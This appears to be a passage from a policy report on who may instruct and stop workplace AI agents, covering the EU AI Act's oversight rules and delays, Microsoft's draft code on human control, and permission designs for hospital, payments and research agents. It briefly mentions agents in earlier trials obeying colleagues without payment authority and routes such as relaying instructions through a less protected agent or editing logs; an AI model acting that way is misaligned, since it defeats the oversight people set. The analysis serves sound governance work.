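The EU's AI Act regulates who must oversee the systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not decide who may talk to an agent. Under Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend the system if it has reason to think its use may present a risk. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

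Under Article 14, overseers should understand the system's limits and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. They must also be able to override or reverse its output. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state".

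The Act requires two people to verify a result separately only when the result identifies a person from biometric data. VDE, a German engineering association, notes exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control. There is no similar rule for payments, so the two-person approval described earlier would be a company's own choice.

Under these rules, a company could appoint qualified overseers and still let everyone else write to the agent's memory. Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff and resources. It also requires them to ensure that input data is relevant to the system's purpose, as far as they control that data. A regulator might apply this requirement to what employees tell an agent, but it offers only weak support for a rule about who may talk to the agent.

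#### When the rules apply

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments were in force by the end of July 2026, and the obligations for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* reports that AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028 to comply.

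Even then, the rules may not cover the three agents considered here. The list of high-risk uses includes analysing CVs and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside the list. Whether the rules cover the hospital assistant depends on its purpose. Sorting emergency patients by urgency is on the list, and a system that helps with diagnosis may count as a medical device, but one that only finds and summarises records may fall into neither category.

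The internal research agent is even less likely to fall under the high-risk rules, because AI research isn't among the listed uses. The Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Stix and colleagues found that some AI laws could apply to systems a company uses only internally, but such coverage would not by itself make the research agent high-risk.

Organisations that use AI also have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whether or not the system is high-risk. The same amending law softened this duty, which previously required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. A company could meet the current duty partly by teaching employees that their remarks may change what a shared agent does for other people.

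### Microsoft's draft rules on human control

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026 and asked the public to comment. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

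Microsoft's draft code of conduct aims to keep humans in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It also bans certain actions, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Because the draft is meant to guide future models, it is evidence of the company's intentions, not of how its current models behave.

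A model that reliably accepted human control would make a company's access limits more effective. For example, a payments agent that lacked a second approval for an invoice would leave it unpaid instead of looking for another way to pay it.

A commitment to human control leaves open which people should have control. A model that readily defers to people could defer to a colleague with no authority over payments, as several agents did in the trials described earlier. The company would still have to decide who may instruct the agent and enforce that decision in software. It would also need to prevent those people from taking away others' right to stop the agent.

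### Three agents compared

The table applies each arrangement to the three agents.

| Arrangement | Hospital records assistant | Payments agent | Internal research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people hold every permission | A nurse who notices a wrong allergy has to find someone who can correct it | Few people can plant a false account number, but few can spot one | Secrets are safer, but a small group could direct the research unseen |
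| Everyone holds every permission | Staff can correct errors quickly, but one wrong rule could affect every ward | Any employee can change how the company pays its suppliers | Any employee or stolen account could influence the next model |
| Many can ask and stop, few can change | Ward staff can flag errors, but still need a fast way to correct a patient's record | Warehouse staff can hold a payment, and accounts staff decide what to do | More researchers can stop a bad experiment, but even their questions may expose secrets |

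The payments agent is the easiest case for giving some rights to many staff and others to only a few. Staff in purchasing, the warehouse and accounts could all ask about the orders they work on and place a short hold on a payment. Only accounts staff could instruct the agent to pay or approve a lasting rule, and a second person would still confirm new bank details.

In the hospital, a strict limit on changes could be dangerous because a nurse who learns that a patient is allergic to penicillin needs to record it immediately. The hospital could let staff add signed information about patients in their care, while a small clinical team controls rules that affect every patient, such as which allergy list the assistant should trust. Staff should be able to ask only about patients they have a reason to treat.

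A hospital also needs a different way to stop the assistant, because shutting it down everywhere at night could delay treatment on every ward. A nurse might instead block one suspect summary and open the original records, leaving whoever is in charge that night to decide whether to stop the assistant more widely. Those records need to remain available without the assistant, or staff may hesitate to stop it even when they have good reason.

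The research agent is the hardest case of the three because the company has a strong reason to let only a small group even ask it questions. An answer about an unreleased model might reveal a dangerous capability or a commercial secret. But limiting who can ask also makes it harder for anyone outside the group to find out what the group is doing.

The company could let researchers ask about their own projects and stop their own experiments, and give broader access to people who need it. The oversight board that Stix and colleagues propose could have direct access to the agent's instructions, memory and logs. If the board stopped the agent, the research team would need the board's consent to restart it. METR points out that someone could still steal a trained model after the company stopped using it.

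The access rules would also have to cover other AI systems, which Apollo Research warns may become users of AI systems inside these companies. Otherwise, a researcher without permission to instruct the main agent could ask a less protected agent to pass on an instruction. The board should also be able to see exchanges between agents, and the people who direct the agents should not be able to edit the logs or dismiss the board members who read them.
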